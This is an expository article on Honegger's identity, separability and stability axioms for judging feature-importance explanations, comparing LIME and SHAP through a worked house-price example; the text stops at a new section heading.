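# Identity, separability and stability: three axioms for feature-importance explanations

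## What are the three axioms, and what do they apply to?

Feature-importance methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. People use them on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often give quite different numbers for the same prediction, so users need a way to judge them. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed three tests, which he called axioms. A method should give identical cases identical explanations (identity), different cases different explanations (separability), and similar cases similar explanations (stability).

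A case here is one row of data and the model's prediction for it, such as a house's size and location and its predicted price. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the explanation of a case as a vector with one entry per feature, which distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the features. Each entry is called an "attribution" or "importance", and it can be negative, as when a house's poor condition lowers its predicted price. These explanations are local, meaning that each applies to a single case. A global ranking might put latitude first for a whole model of house prices, but it does not explain why a particular house is expensive.

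An example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, shows why feature-importance numbers are useful. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. The explanation of one prediction gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data, which nobody could have detected from its accuracy score alone.

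### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands, by this formula:

price = 200 + 2·size + 20·location + 0·weather

Location is a rating, and weather is the weather on the day of the sale, which the model takes as an input but multiplies by zero. The average house has size 100 and location 5, so its price is 200 + 200 + 100 = 500. House A has size 120 and location 7, so its price is 200 + 240 + 140 = 580. An explanation of house A's price should account for the full 580, or at least for the 80 above the average house's price. The formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, which makes it easy to see what each method does.

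### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

LIME, a method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box, only feeding it inputs and collecting its predictions. For house A, it works as follows.

1. The user picks house A as the case to explain.
2. LIME draws many artificial houses at random by varying the feature values, and obtains the model's price for each.
3. It weights each artificial house by its closeness to house A.
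4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted houses and their prices.
5. It reports the coefficients of the simple model as the explanation.

The weights fall off quickly with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the case and σ is a width that somebody has to choose. An artificial house at distance σ counts about 37% as much as one right next to house A, and one at twice that distance counts less than 2% as much. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, π stands for the weights, L is the weighted squared error of g in imitating f, and Ω is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g. For text and images, g takes yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word is present or whether a patch of the picture is visible, instead of the raw inputs.

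On the house model, a version of LIME that fits an unpenalised linear regression to the raw features gives (2, 20, 0) for size, location and weather. These numbers are slopes, so one more unit of size adds 2 to the price near house A. A version that first rescales the features or sorts them into bins would give different numbers. Because the house model is linear, the slopes hold everywhere. On a curved model they hold only near the case being explained, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model bends sharply even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

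SHAP starts from a different problem, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied in the early 1950s. He asked how players who cooperate should divide their joint earnings when some contributed more than others. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the gap between the prediction and the average prediction as the earnings. For house A, this gap is 80, which SHAP divides among the features.

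Write v(S) for the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in the set S, and n for the number of features. The importance of feature i is then its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The right-hand bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i is added to S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the expected prediction when i is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

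With no features known, the expected price of house A is 500. Revealing the size raises it to 540, and then revealing the location raises it to 580. If the location is revealed first, it raises the price to 540, and the size then raises it to 580. Revealing the weather never changes the price. Size and location therefore each add 40 in all six orders, so the explanation of house A is (40, 40, 0). For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average. This gives 2 × 20 = 40 for size, 20 × 2 = 40 for location and 0 for weather.

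Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Suppose the model also added a bonus of 12 to the price of any house with size above 110 and location above 6, and suppose unknown features are set to the average house's values. The predicted price of house A is now 592. Size adds 40 if it comes before location and 52 if it comes after, because the bonus is credited to whichever feature comes second. The same is true of location, so each feature's Shapley value is 46, the average of 40 and 52.

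This fairness requires a lot of computation, since the number of sets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by approximating Shapley values with a weighted regression much like LIME's, but with different weights, though it can still be slow. With 19 features, Honegger needed more than five minutes on an ordinary machine to explain one prediction of a neural network, whereas a special algorithm for ensembles of decision trees produced 200,000 explanations in seconds.

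The vector (40, 40, 0) satisfies two properties, dummy and completeness. The dummy property requires that a feature the model never uses, such as weather, gets zero importance. Completeness, usually called efficiency for Shapley values, requires that the importances add up to the prediction minus a reference value, here 580 − 500. LIME's (2, 20, 0) sums to 22, which does not correspond to any price. LIME's numbers are rates of change and SHAP's are shares of a total, so this is not a flaw in LIME, but it does mean that nobody can judge the two methods by comparing their numbers directly.

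### The axioms as Honegger states them

Honegger's wording is short:

- Identity: "Identical objects must have identical explanations"
- Separability: "Non-identical objects can not have identical explanations"
- Stability: "Similar objects must have similar explanations"

In the paper, "object" means a case, which is a row in a table with its feature values and the model's prediction. "Explanation" means the importances of all the features of that case. The explanation of house A is therefore the whole vector (40, 40, 0), not just the statement that size and location mattered most. Two houses can have prices that depend on the same two features and still have different explanations if any of the importances differ.

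Identity is based on the idea that a repeated question should get the same answer. Honegger imagines a house priced 20 above the average. On the first request, the method attributes 10 to its size and 10 to its pool. On the second, it attributes 15 to its location and 5 to its garage. A user who has seen both explanations no longer knows why the house costs what it does.

For separability, he imagines a model that prices one house at 500 and another at 450. The houses must differ in some way, or the model would have priced them the same, so the reasons for the prices must differ too. He extends this to two different houses both priced at 400, arguing that different features led to the same price. This extension is less obvious, and he makes it only on the condition that the model has no more freedom than it needs to represent its prediction function (the degrees-of-freedom condition).

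The stability axiom is based on the idea that a slight change in a learning algorithm's data should change its result only slightly. Two nearly identical houses priced at 500 and 501 should have nearly identical explanations, and a house at twice the price should have a substantially different explanation.

Identity and separability also have a compact formal version. Write x for the feature vector of a case, ε for its explanation, and d for a distance. Then for any two cases a and b:

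identity: if d(xₐ, x_b) = 0, then d(εₐ, ε_b) = 0

separability: if d(xₐ, x_b) ≠ 0, then d(εₐ, ε_b) > 0

Identity and separability together require that two cases have the same explanation exactly when the cases are identical. In mathematical terms, identity makes the explanation a function of the case, and separability makes that function one-to-one. Stability can't be stated as briefly, and Honegger defines it differently for models that predict a number and models that predict a class.

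All three axioms hold the model fixed. They compare house A with another house, or with itself on a second request, under the same price formula. They don't cover whether two different models that make the same predictions should get the same explanations.

### From a thesis to a survey

Honegger wrote the work as his master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in collaboration with anacision, a German data-science consultancy, and submitted it in August 2018. The firm's clients wanted models for tasks such as forecasting machine failures, and they insisted on forecasts that were both accurate and understandable. Explanation methods were meant to provide both, but while engineers had many standard measures for comparing prediction models, they had none for comparing explanation methods.

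Researchers had mostly made such comparisons with questionnaires that showed people two explanations of the same prediction and asked which was better. Honegger found this slow, expensive and tedious, and wanted a procedure that a computer could run. His framework belongs to a category he takes from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, "functionally grounded" evaluation, in which a formal definition replaces human judges. This is the cheapest kind of evaluation, and its value depends on how closely the definition matches the judgments people would have made. His evidence for that match is indirect. The axioms favoured SHAP over LIME, as had an earlier user study by Lundberg and Lee. He did not run a user study himself, and lists this among the limitations of the thesis.

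Within a year of Honegger's master's thesis, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) gave a good summary of the three axioms in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a long survey in the journal *Electronics*, with a sentence or two of intuition for each. Their restatement is close but not neutral. They justify identity by arguing that equal cases should get equal predictions and, consequently, equal importances. They also present two older axioms, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for explanations of neural networks, as the foundation of the framework. Honegger is more guarded, taking the word "axiom" from Sundararajan and colleagues and suggesting that their two axioms could serve as a refinement of separability. In a table matching axioms to desirable properties of explanations, Carvalho and colleagues list identity and separability under fidelity, meaning how well an explanation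 approximates the black box's prediction. This is a bold classification, since neither axiom compares an explanation with what the model does.

Work on evaluating explanations now draws on both the survey and the thesis. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, cites the survey when discussing whether a method gives the same explanation when repeated. An online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, credits the thesis with measures of identity (the fraction of identical explanations over repeated runs) and separability (the fraction of cases or pairs of cases whose explanations differ).

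### What kind of axiom these are

Honegger means less by "axiom" than the word might suggest. In the theory of the Shapley value, a few modest-looking axioms leave exactly one way to divide the total. Honegger names three of them, the dummy property, efficiency and symmetry (two features that always make the same difference get the same importance), and says that these three single out the Shapley values.

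These three requirements do not single out the Shapley values. A rule that splits the gap equally among all the features that ever change the prediction also satisfies them. For example, a house with size 130 and location 6 also costs 580, and its Shapley values are (60, 20, 0), while the equal split gives (40, 40, 0). The equal split does not violate symmetry, because size and location do not make the same difference here. The standard theorem excludes this rule with a fourth axiom, additivity, which requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its importances are the sums of theirs.

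Lundberg and Lee get uniqueness from a different requirement, which they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of the other features, its importance must not fall. Equal splitting can violate this. If location had a weight of 40 instead of 20, the gap for this house would be 100 and each feature would receive 50. Lowering the weight back to 20 would reduce the importance of size from 50 to 40, even though size still contributes 60.

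Even this theorem singles out one method only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be unknown. One can fill in the missing values from all the data, or only from cases that resemble what is already known about the house. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

Many methods can satisfy identity, separability and stability. If a method satisfies all three, doubling every number it produces gives another method that does too. Identical explanations stay identical, different ones stay different, and whichever explanations were closest to each other still are. But the doubled method violates completeness, because House A now gets (80, 80, 0), which adds up to 160, when the gap to explain is 80.

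Honegger introduces the axioms as proxies for the quality of an explanation. He holds that they are necessary for interpretability but not sufficient, because what a person can understand remains partly subjective. Each axiom is stated for every case or every pair of cases, so a single counterexample would refute it. Honegger thinks it would be silly, though, to reject a method for breaking separability in ten cases out of twenty thousand. He therefore reports the percentage of checks that a method passes, so a method might score 100% on identity, 95% on separability and 90% on stability.

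When Sarpong and Commey write that a method satisfies completeness, they mean a theorem about the method that holds on every dataset. A separability score of 95%, by contrast, is a measurement of a method on a particular model and sample of cases, and it may differ on another dataset. "Necessary" is also weaker than it sounds, since Honegger asks only that a method fulfil the axioms at least partially and sets no percentage below which it fails.

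### Why only feature importances

The framework applies to methods that explain a prediction after the model has made it and give the explanation as absolute or relative feature importances. The model may predict a number or a class. The method may treat the model as a black box, as LIME does, or use its internal structure, as some methods for neural networks do.

The limit comes from the distance d in the formal version. Importances for the same features form vectors of equal length, and there are many standard ways to measure the distance between two such vectors. LIME's numbers are slopes and SHAP's are shares, but this doesn't matter because each comparison stays within one method and a distance of zero is zero in any unit. Other kinds of explanation are harder to compare this way. One method returns a rule ("income above 80 and deposit above 10%, therefore approved"), and another returns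 a counterfactual, an altered version of the case that would have got a different prediction. Someone could define a distance between two rules, but the definition would be a further assumption, and the stability score would depend on it.

Carvalho and colleagues call the restriction to feature-importance explanations a "clear limitation" of the framework. It mainly affects stability. Checking identity or separability only requires recognising whether two explanations are the same, which is as easy for rules as for vectors. DFKI notes that the separability measure may well extend to other types of explanation. Stability requires judging how similar two explanations are, which is hard to do without numbers.

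## Must the same case always get the same explanation?

The argument for identity is that a model computes its prediction for a case by the same steps every time, so nothing changes between two requests that could justify a different explanation. Honegger gives two explanations of one house, the first by size and pool and the second by location and garage. Both add up to 20, so each would pass a completeness check, and the problem shows only when someone compares them.

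In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP twice on a loan applicant whom a neural network had confidently rejected. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The model, applicant and prediction were the same both times, but the two lists would give an applicant different ideas about how to improve their chances.

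### A test for randomness

Honegger's formula for the identity axiom requires a distance of zero between the explanations of identical cases. He also defines an explanation as the output of a function, which has only one output for each input. Taken literally, these definitions mean that every method satisfies the axiom. A method can fail only if the formula compares explanations from two separate requests for the same case, which is how Honegger tests it.

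Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, build the two requests into their version:

identity score = average over cases x of ‖g(f, x) − g(f, x)‖₀

Here f is the model and g is the explanation method. Bhatt and colleagues specify that the two terms come from separate calls with the same input, so they don't necessarily cancel. The norm with the subscript 0 counts the entries that differ, and the best possible score is zero. If one call on house A returns (40, 40, 0) and the next returns (43, 38, 0), house A scores 2. It would also score 2 if the second call returned (40.001, 39.999, 0).

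Any method whose output depends only on the model and the case gets that best score, because it repeats the same calculation every time it is called on that case. A method that always credits the whole 80 of house A to the weather passes, and so does one that returns (1, 2, 3) for every house without using the model. Bhatt and colleagues remark that the criterion "favors non-stochastic explanation functions", and it does so regardless of how good their explanations are. Honegger notes that one can often tell whether a method passes by checking in its documentation whether it uses random numbers.

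### Where the randomness comes from

LIME draws its artificial houses at random, so each run fits the regression to different houses and gets somewhat different coefficients. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out a second source of randomness in the standard implementation for tabular data, which sorts feature values into bins, samples a bin, and then draws a random value from inside it. The noise is easier to see when LIME reports only a few features, because a small shift in the coefficients can replace one feature on the list with another. In *S-LIME* (2021), 100 runs of LIME on a single prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data consistently selected only three features. With images, LIME hides random patches, and *SAM* (2020) reports that the resulting maps often change when only the random numbers change.

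Exact Shapley values involve no randomness. House A's three features form eight sets, and a computer can go through them all. The 19 features in Honegger's machine-failure data form 524,288 sets, so Kernel SHAP examines only a random sample of them. It also estimates the prediction for each set by filling in the missing features from other rows of the data, known as the background, and users usually supply a random sample of rows for this too.

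In the house model, the importance of size for house A is 2 × (120 − average size), so it depends on which background houses are used. If they average 98 instead of 100, the importance is 44, and if they average 103, it is 34. If house sizes have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 100 randomly chosen houses has a standard deviation of 25/√100 = 2.5, so the importance of size has a run-to-run standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 background houses, this falls to 0.5.

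Sampling noise generally shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. If computing time grew in proportion, Honegger's five minutes for one explanation would become more than eight hours. LIME has the same trade-off between speed and consistency. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best way to speed it up is to query the black box less often, which makes repeated explanations less consistent.

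### When noise changes the answer

House B has size 120 and location 6.9, and its exact importances are 40 for size and 38 for location. If the estimate of each importance varies between runs, independently and normally distributed around its exact value with a standard deviation of 5, then the size estimate minus the location estimate averages 2, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. This difference falls below zero in about 39% of runs, and in those runs the user is wrongly told that location mattered more than size. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the order is wrong in only about 0.2% of runs.

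Both versions fail an exact-match test because two runs will almost never agree to the last decimal. But one version shows users the wrong leading feature two times in five, while the other does so about once in 400.

Real uses of SHAP can be as noisy as the first version. Hwang and colleagues explained each case five times, using 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's official tutorials. For a neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. With the same type of model on two much smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. The borrower data has ten features, which form 1,024 possible sets, and Kernel SHAP could examine up to 1,024 sets, so most of this noise probably came from the background rows.

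The importance values changed little between runs. The straight-line distance between the explanations from two runs almost never exceeded what Hwang and colleagues would expect between two randomly generated explanations. But people mostly read these explanations as ranked lists, and small changes are enough to reorder features with nearly equal importances.

### Can a method with a random element be accurate?

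Honegger claims that a method that gives identical cases different explanations "cannot possibly be accurate". This is true if "accurate" means exactly right, because at most one of two different explanations of the same case can match the exact one. But accuracy usually comes in degrees. If the exact explanation of house B is (40, 38, 0), a method that always returns (60, 18, 0) satisfies identity but is off by 20 on the first two features every time. An estimate with a standard deviation of 0.5 varies between runs but falls within 1 of the exact value in about 95% of them. Honegger himself writes that sampled estimates of Shapley values improve with repetition, which fits badly with his claim.

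Covert and Lee (2020) argue for the random method in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They prove that Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the number of sampled sets grows. They also explained one prediction about a person's income 250 times and found that nearly all of the error was variance, which differs from run to run, rather than bias, which pushes every run in the same direction.

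Variance is the more manageable kind of error, because the user can measure it and reduce it by sampling more. Covert and Lee compute several smaller estimates alongside the main one, measure how much they differ, and scale the result down to match the full sample size. This gives a confidence interval for each importance and a rule for when to stop sampling. Sampling ends once the largest standard deviation is below, for example, 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest importance. For house B the gap is 40, so sampling would continue until the largest standard deviation fell below 0.4. Covert and Lee also found that pairing every sampled set of features with the set of all the other features made the calculation about nine times faster on average.

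This answers Honegger only where the error is both small and known. Covert and Lee's intervals for SHAP cover only the sampling of feature sets, so they are too narrow if the background rows also change between runs. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) reports that one way of estimating Kernel SHAP's variance occasionally gave highly erroneous results. The original Kernel SHAP gives no interval, so someone who runs it once and gets (47, 35, 0) for house B can't tell whether the gap of 12 is more than noise. Honegger's claim is too strong, but a failed identity test is a good reason to ask how large the noise is.

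### Fixing the seed

A computer's random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With a fixed seed, LIME draws the same artificial houses every time and returns the same explanation. *Explainability Fact Sheets* suggests fixing the seed as one way to make LIME consistent. Honegger still counts a method as violating identity if the user has to fix a seed to get the same explanation each time.

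The noisy version of SHAP shows why he is right to be suspicious. With one seed it might return (47, 35, 0) for house B on every request, and with another it might always return (36, 41, 0). Both pass an exact-match test, but fixing the seed brings neither result closer to (40, 38, 0). Someone who wanted location to come first could try seeds until it did.

His rule is hard to enforce, however. If a package's developers write a seed into the code, users get matching explanations without setting one, and the package gets a perfect score on any test that only compares outputs. Setting a seed also may not control every source of randomness. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for Kernel SHAP's choice of feature sets had no effect when the algorithm sampled them.

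Fixing the seed is useful because it lets an auditor reproduce the explanation that a bank gave a customer. To find out whether that explanation was reliable, the auditor should try other seeds and see whether it changes.

### Removing the randomness

Zafar and Khan's *DLIME* (2019) is a version of LIME without random sampling, intended for medical diagnosis. It first sorts the training data into clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. To explain a new patient, it finds the most similar patient in the training data and fits a linear regression to everyone in that patient's cluster. None of these steps uses random numbers, so the same patient always gets the same explanation.

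Zafar and Khan compared the two methods on three medical datasets and two types of model, explaining one randomly chosen patient ten times in each setting. They measured disagreement with the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of features appearing in either of two explanations that do not appear in both. LIME's average distance ranged from 9% to 58%, with much higher values for the neural networks than for the random forests. DLIME's distance was zero in every setting, as its design guarantees.

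Zafar and Khan didn't measure how well either method's regression matched the black box, and DLIME's may match it less well. LIME used 5,000 artificial cases per explanation. The hepatitis dataset had 20 features and 80 usable patients, of whom 64 were used for training. DLIME divided those 64 into two clusters, so the smaller had at most 32 patients. *OptiLIME* (2020) makes the general criticism that DLIME's approach may approximate the model badly where there are few training points, and Zafar and Khan concede that the size of the dataset may affect accuracy.

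SHAP offers clearer evidence that a steadier method can be further from the right answer. Users can supply a K-means summary of the data as the background instead of random rows. K-means is an algorithm that groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that using this summary made runs differ much less. They then compared the explanations with a reference that used the full training data as background. On the borrower data, the K-means explanations were roughly three to eight times as far from the reference as those from random rows. When the model was a decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference by more than a set threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. Hwang and colleagues don't call this an error, because a different background defines different Shapley values. But a user who wanted importances relative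 to the actual data would instead get repeatable importances relative to the summary.

Other remedies keep the random sampling but draw more samples. *S-LIME* increases the number of artificial cases until the choice of features stabilizes. One can also run LIME many times and compute statistics over the results, though *Green LIME* (2025) points out that this takes a lot of computation.

### Measuring how much the explanations vary

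Several researchers have replaced the exact match with a more graded criterion. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) requires only that repeated explanations be statistically equal. *BayLIME* measures how well the feature rankings from repeated runs agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also measures how much each importance varies, since two runs can rank the features identically and still give different numbers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) averages the cosine similarity between pairs of explanations, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This measure can be lenient, as the explanations (47, 35, 0) and (36, 41, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although they rank different features first.

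Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down the ranking a user can trust the order. They run a method many times on one case, which gives a distribution of importances for each feature. For two features with distributions p and q, they define the distance

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two features' distributions is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every two of the top k features are at least a chosen distance apart, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9.

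For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the distance is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For house B, the means of size and location differ by 2. With σ = 5, the distance between them is 0.27, so k is 1 and the user can't trust even the order of the top two. With σ = 0.5, the distance is 0.98, and k is 3 because the weather always gets zero and is easy to tell apart from the others. The exact-match test missed this difference. Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 0.9 requires the means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. With that gap, independent importances swap places in about 3% of runs.

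Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases in four datasets. They tested LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual method called DiCE, and a baseline that assigned importances at random. Their figures for a random forest imply the following comparison of k between SHAP and LIME:

| Dataset | SHAP higher | Equal | LIME higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
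| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile phones | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP also did better with the three other types of model tested. Its perfect record on the first two datasets came from a sample so large that its numbers barely changed between runs. DiCE did poorly, and on the mobile phone data the random baseline matched DiCE's k in 82% of cases. For LIME, SHAP and DiCE, far fewer than 50 runs gave similar results, although five runs somewhat overstated the separation on the mobile phone data. A user can therefore make this kind of check without much computation.

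A low k can result from a tie between features rather than a flaw in the method. House A's exact importances are 40 for size and 40 for location, so no amount of sampling will reveal a correct order. A high k doesn't mean that the explanation is right, because, as Conti and colleagues point out, a method can get a perfect score by converging on arbitrary numbers, as long as they are distinct.

Their term "separability" is also likely to confuse readers of Honegger. They mean the separation between features within the explanation of one case, while his axiom compares the explanations of different cases. A method that returned (60, 18, 0) for every house would have perfect separability in their sense but would violate Honegger's axiom for every pair of different houses.

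## Must different cases get different explanations?

House D has size 140 and location 5, so the formula prices it at 200 + 280 + 100 = 580. House A has the same price, but for different reasons. House A is larger than average and has a better location, and its SHAP explanation is (40, 40, 0). House D has an average location and is expensive only because of its size, so its explanation is (80, 0, 0). A method that returned (40, 40, 0) for both would attribute 40 to house D's location, although that location is exactly average.

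Honegger's separability axiom rules this out. For his easier pair of houses, priced at 500 and 450, completeness already guarantees different explanations, because two explanations with different sums can't be the same vector. So for methods that satisfy completeness, separability adds a requirement only when two predictions are equal, as they are for houses A and D.

### One explanation per case

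The axiom's formula requires d(εₐ, ε_b) > 0 whenever d(xₐ, x_b) ≠ 0, so no two different cases can share an explanation. This is a strong requirement, because someone who knows the model and the method could in principle work out the case from its explanation alone. SHAP comes close to meeting it on the house model. A house's size is 100 plus half the importance of size, and its location is 5 plus a twentieth of the importance of location, so (40, 40, 0) can only belong to a house with size 120 and location 7. But the weather on the day of the sale can't be worked out from the vector. To satisfy the formula for every pair of houses, the three numbers would have to encode the weather too, although it has no effect on the price.

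To test a method, Honegger generates explanations for at least a representative part of the dataset and looks for duplicates. If no two rows are the same, he expects no two explanations to be the same either. The score depends on whether one counts single explanations or pairs. Suppose ten houses out of 1,000 share one explanation and the other 990 each have their own. Then 1% of the houses have a duplicated explanation, but only 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs of houses share one, which is less than 0.01%. Honegger counts pairs for his house-price data and single explanations for his machine-failure data, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

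Bhatt and colleagues use an average instead of a count:

separability score = average over pairs of different cases x and z of ‖g(f, x) − g(f, z)‖₀

The norm counts the entries that differ, as in their identity score, but here a higher score is better. Houses A and D score 2 because their importances differ for size and location but not for weather. A pair with the same explanation scores 0, though a few such pairs will barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of pairs.

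Random noise makes both tests easy to pass. A method that ignores the model and draws three new random numbers for every request will almost never produce the same vector twice. It will also get the highest possible score from Bhatt and colleagues' formula, since all three entries will differ in nearly every pair. Noise also helps sensible methods pass. If SHAP draws new background houses for each request, two houses whose exact explanations are the same will get slightly different ones. A separability score is therefore informative only if the method passes the identity test or has little noise. For a noisy method, one should check whether explanations differ more between two cases than between repeated runs on the same case.

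### The degrees-of-freedom condition

Honegger restricts the separability axiom to models with no more degrees of freedom than they need to represent their prediction function. A degree of freedom is, roughly, something in a model that can vary independently, such as an adjustable weight. In his example, two card transactions have the same features except that the weather was rainy for one and sunny for the other. The weather has nothing to do with fraud, so the model flags both transactions and the method explains both the same way. Honegger considers this correct. Without the weather feature, the two transactions would be the same case, and the identity axiom would require the same explanation.

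The same thing happens in the house model. House C matches house A in size and location but sold in different weather. Both houses have a price of 580 and a SHAP explanation of (40, 40, 0). Any other result would be strange, since the houses differ only in weather, which doesn't affect the price.

Honegger's formal notation handles this example differently, by defining x as the vector of a case's "relevant features". If weather is not relevant, houses A and C have the same x, the distance between them is zero, and separability does not apply to them, so the example needs no extra condition. But Honegger does not explain how to find out which features are relevant. In the house formula, the zero coefficient shows that weather is irrelevant. With a black box, people use explanation methods to find out which features matter, so a test of such a method should not rely on the method's own answer.

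The condition also makes the test hard to fail. Honegger expects no duplicates "as long as the DOF assumption holds", but his procedure doesn't check that assumption, so a defender of the method can attribute any duplicates to the model violating it.

### The passage behind the condition

Honegger takes the condition from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), and Carvalho and colleagues repeat it with the same citation. But the cited passage is about a different problem. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network with more freedom than it needs to represent a function, so that two sets of parameter values can compute the same function. Training may produce either set, depending, for example, on the random starting values. They consider it undesirable for explanations to differ for this reason.

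Suppose a network computes the size part of the price by multiplying size by two weights in turn. The weights could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 4 and 0.5. Each pair multiplies size by 2, so no house's price changes. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that the same house could get different explanations depending on the weights, whereas Honegger's weather example is about two houses that get the same explanation.

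Spare weights do not cause duplicates in exact SHAP, which depends only on the model's predictions and the background data. Houses A and D get (40, 40, 0) and (80, 0, 0) whichever weights the network has. Unused inputs cause duplicates even when there are no alternative parameter settings. If the features can vary freely, 200, 2, 20 and 0 are the only coefficients that give the house formula's prices, yet houses A and C still share an explanation. Honegger's wording could fairly be read as counting the weather coefficient as one parameter too many, since a formula without it gives the same prices, but the cited passage does not describe that case.

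### Duplicates without any surplus

Different cases can also get the same explanation when a model has no unused inputs and no spare parameters. For example, a small decision tree might split on whether a house's size is above 110 and, only if it is, on whether its location is above 6. The tree needs both splits to produce its three possible prices. If size and location are independent and half of all houses lie above each threshold, the average price is 500 and the Shapley values are as follows.

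| House | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size above 110, location above 6 | 600 | 70 | 30 |
| Size above 110, location 6 or below | 520 | 50 | −30 |
| Size 110 or below, location above 6 | 440 | −70 | 10 |
| Size 110 or below, location 6 or below | 440 | −50 | −10 |

There are only four explanations for all possible houses. A house with size 120 and location 7 gets (70, 30), and so does a house with size 300 and location 9. It is correct for them to share an explanation, because the model's output for a house depends only on which side of each threshold its size and location fall.

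Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that with every decision tree, some different cases get the same explanation. Extending each split across the whole range of the features forms a grid, and all cases in one cell have the same Shapley values, except those exactly on a boundary. The theorem covers marginal Shapley values, which fill in unknown features from all the data, and TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for trees that Honegger used. An ensemble adds up many trees, so its grid is much finer and duplicates are rarer, but two cases in the same cell still share an explanation.

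Plain gradients do much worse. A gradient lists the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature, and on the house model it is (2, 20, 0) for every house. With the weather removed from the model, it is (2, 20) for every house, so every pair of different houses violates separability. The gradient correctly gives the model's rates of change but contains no information about the particular house.

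Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly multiply a linear model's coefficients by the feature values. This gives (240, 140) for house A and (280, 100) for house D, so the two houses get different explanations. But the multiplication adds no information about the model. The explanations differ only because the coefficients have been multiplied by each house's own size and location.

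SHAP can also give different cases the same explanation when the model is smooth and every feature matters. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected prediction is zero until every feature is known, so each of the d features gets an equal share of the prediction, f(x)/d. With two features, the cases (2, 6), (3, 4) and (1, 12) all have a prediction of 12 and an explanation of (6, 6).

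These duplicates are harder to defend than the tree's. Raising the first feature from 2 to 3 in the case (2, 6) changes the prediction from 12 to 18, but the explanation (6, 6) doesn't show the difference between 2 and 3. Kumar and colleagues make the related complaint that the features get equal credit even if one has a much larger value than the other.

Other duplicates arise when software shortens the explanations:

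- **Rounding:** a house with size 120.1 and location 7 has the exact explanation (40.2, 40, 0), which becomes house A's explanation when rounded to whole numbers.
- **Binning:** a method that replaces each size with a range, such as 110 to 130, cannot reflect differences within the range.
- **Top-k lists:** a list that names only the most important features has few possible values. Honegger's housing data had 16 features, which allow 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ranked lists of three. He explained 5,355 houses, so such lists would have had to repeat, however good the method.

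Honegger compared whole vectors, which avoids the problem with lists. He still found duplicates among LIME's explanations, even though LIME's random sampling should almost always make them differ. Rounding or binning may have caused the duplicates.

### The clash with the dummy property

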